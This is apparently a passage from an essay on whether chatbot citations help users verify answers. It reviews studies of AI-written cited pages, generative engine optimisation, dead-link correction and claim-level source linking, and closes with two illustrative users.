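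The researchers measured only trust, so their experiment can't show whether opening a page corrects a false belief. The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people who could only look things up did much better than people who also saw the AI's answers. Outside evidence seems to help people who use it, but an answer from an AI can make them less likely to use it.

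AI summaries also seem to reduce how much people read elsewhere. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Readers who check one answer in ten will miss about nine in ten faulty answers, even if they spot every fault in the answers they check.

Professionals use links as a sign of quality too. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study, some American and Dutch doctors said they checked a chatbot's answer by considering how reliable its sources were, and that references gave them a sense of security. This is better than ignoring the sources, and a doctor may well recognise a poor medical site. But the audit of AI Overviews suggests that a site's reputation is a poor guide to whether the page supports the claim.

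### Sources written by AI or planted for it

A user who checks that a cited page supports a claim is no better informed if the page is unreliable, and another chatbot may have written it. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then checked the 19,154 cited pages they could read with a program that detects AI-written text.

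The program classed about 16% of the pages as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Allaham and Diakopoulos treat these figures as a lower bound, because the program missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. The 31% figure assumes that AI wrote every article on those sites.

The study didn't test whether these AI-written pages were accurate. They can be, but they may not be independent sources. If one model invents a date and a website publishes it, a second chatbot can cite the website, and the user will see what looks like outside confirmation. Copies of human-written articles can create the same illusion. The Tow Center found that chatbots sometimes linked to copies of news stories on other sites, and five links to copies of one story should count as one source.

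Other pages are written to influence chatbots. Companies now practise "generative engine optimisation", which means writing pages so that AI search tools will cite them. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that publish AI-written lists of the best products that rank their own first. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that a citation doesn't show that the source is credible or that it supports the chatbot's answer. It also reports that between 71.4% and 86.3% of the sources in another audit were credible, depending on the chatbot and the topic.

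Governments have similar motives, and pro-Russian networks publish large numbers of articles that chatbots may find. But in the July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots debunked most of the false stories and cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search engines linked to them. Citing such a site isn't always a failure. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

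False stories are hardest to catch before anyone has published a correction, but chatbots sometimes repeat them even afterwards. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave it misinformation both before and after it published its own articles about the material.

### Making sources easier to check

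Dead links are the easiest fault to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. The tool doesn't test whether a working page supports the claim, so it could make a bad citation look more convincing.

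A chatbot could show the relevant passage beside each claim, so that readers could check whether the source supports it without searching a long page. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes something similar for research agents. Each claim would have its own link to the evidence, and the system would show contradictions between sources. The aim is to make checking easy enough that people do it.

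*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a working system that splits a medical answer into single facts and links each one to passages in source documents. It cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted recommendations in this format much more than recommendations with traditional explanations. More trust is an improvement only if the recommendations are correct. Uncertainty marks have already led some users to check less, and a passage beside every claim could have the same effect. A better test would include some passages that don't support their claims and count how many of those passages readers notice.

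### When a link gives a user real evidence

Defenders of AI search can argue that citations let users check outside evidence instead of taking the chatbot's word. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when he needs sources outside his own field. In one case, a chatbot found and summarised the only debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. He also recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it, which he says usually produces a better answer. This is more useful than asking "Are you sure?" if it leads to a new search, though the user still depends on the same chatbot to interpret what it finds.

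The argument works for someone like Caulfield, who uses the answer to find sources and then reads them. It fails if the source isn't independent, doesn't support the claim or goes unread. A user who sees a link but doesn't open it is still relying on the chatbot, with slightly more confidence than before. Reading every source would use up much of the time the chatbot saves, but a user can reasonably check only the claims that they plan to act on or that contradict something they saw.

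For the woman at the library, the date of the source matters as much as its quality. The chatbot might support its denial with a link to the library's own website, which lists the usual opening hours. The page is genuine and reputable, and it seems to show that the library is open, but it predates the fire. A fire service report from that morning would be real evidence, and she could read it in a minute.

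A search is less likely to help the man with the email. If the chatbot searches for signs that a colleague is reading someone's messages, the query already contains his suspicion, and the results will mostly describe colleagues who were reading them. An article listing such signs could support everything the chatbot tells him about snooping in general but would contain nothing about his colleague. The evidence he needs is in the office's shared calendar, which a web search can't reach.
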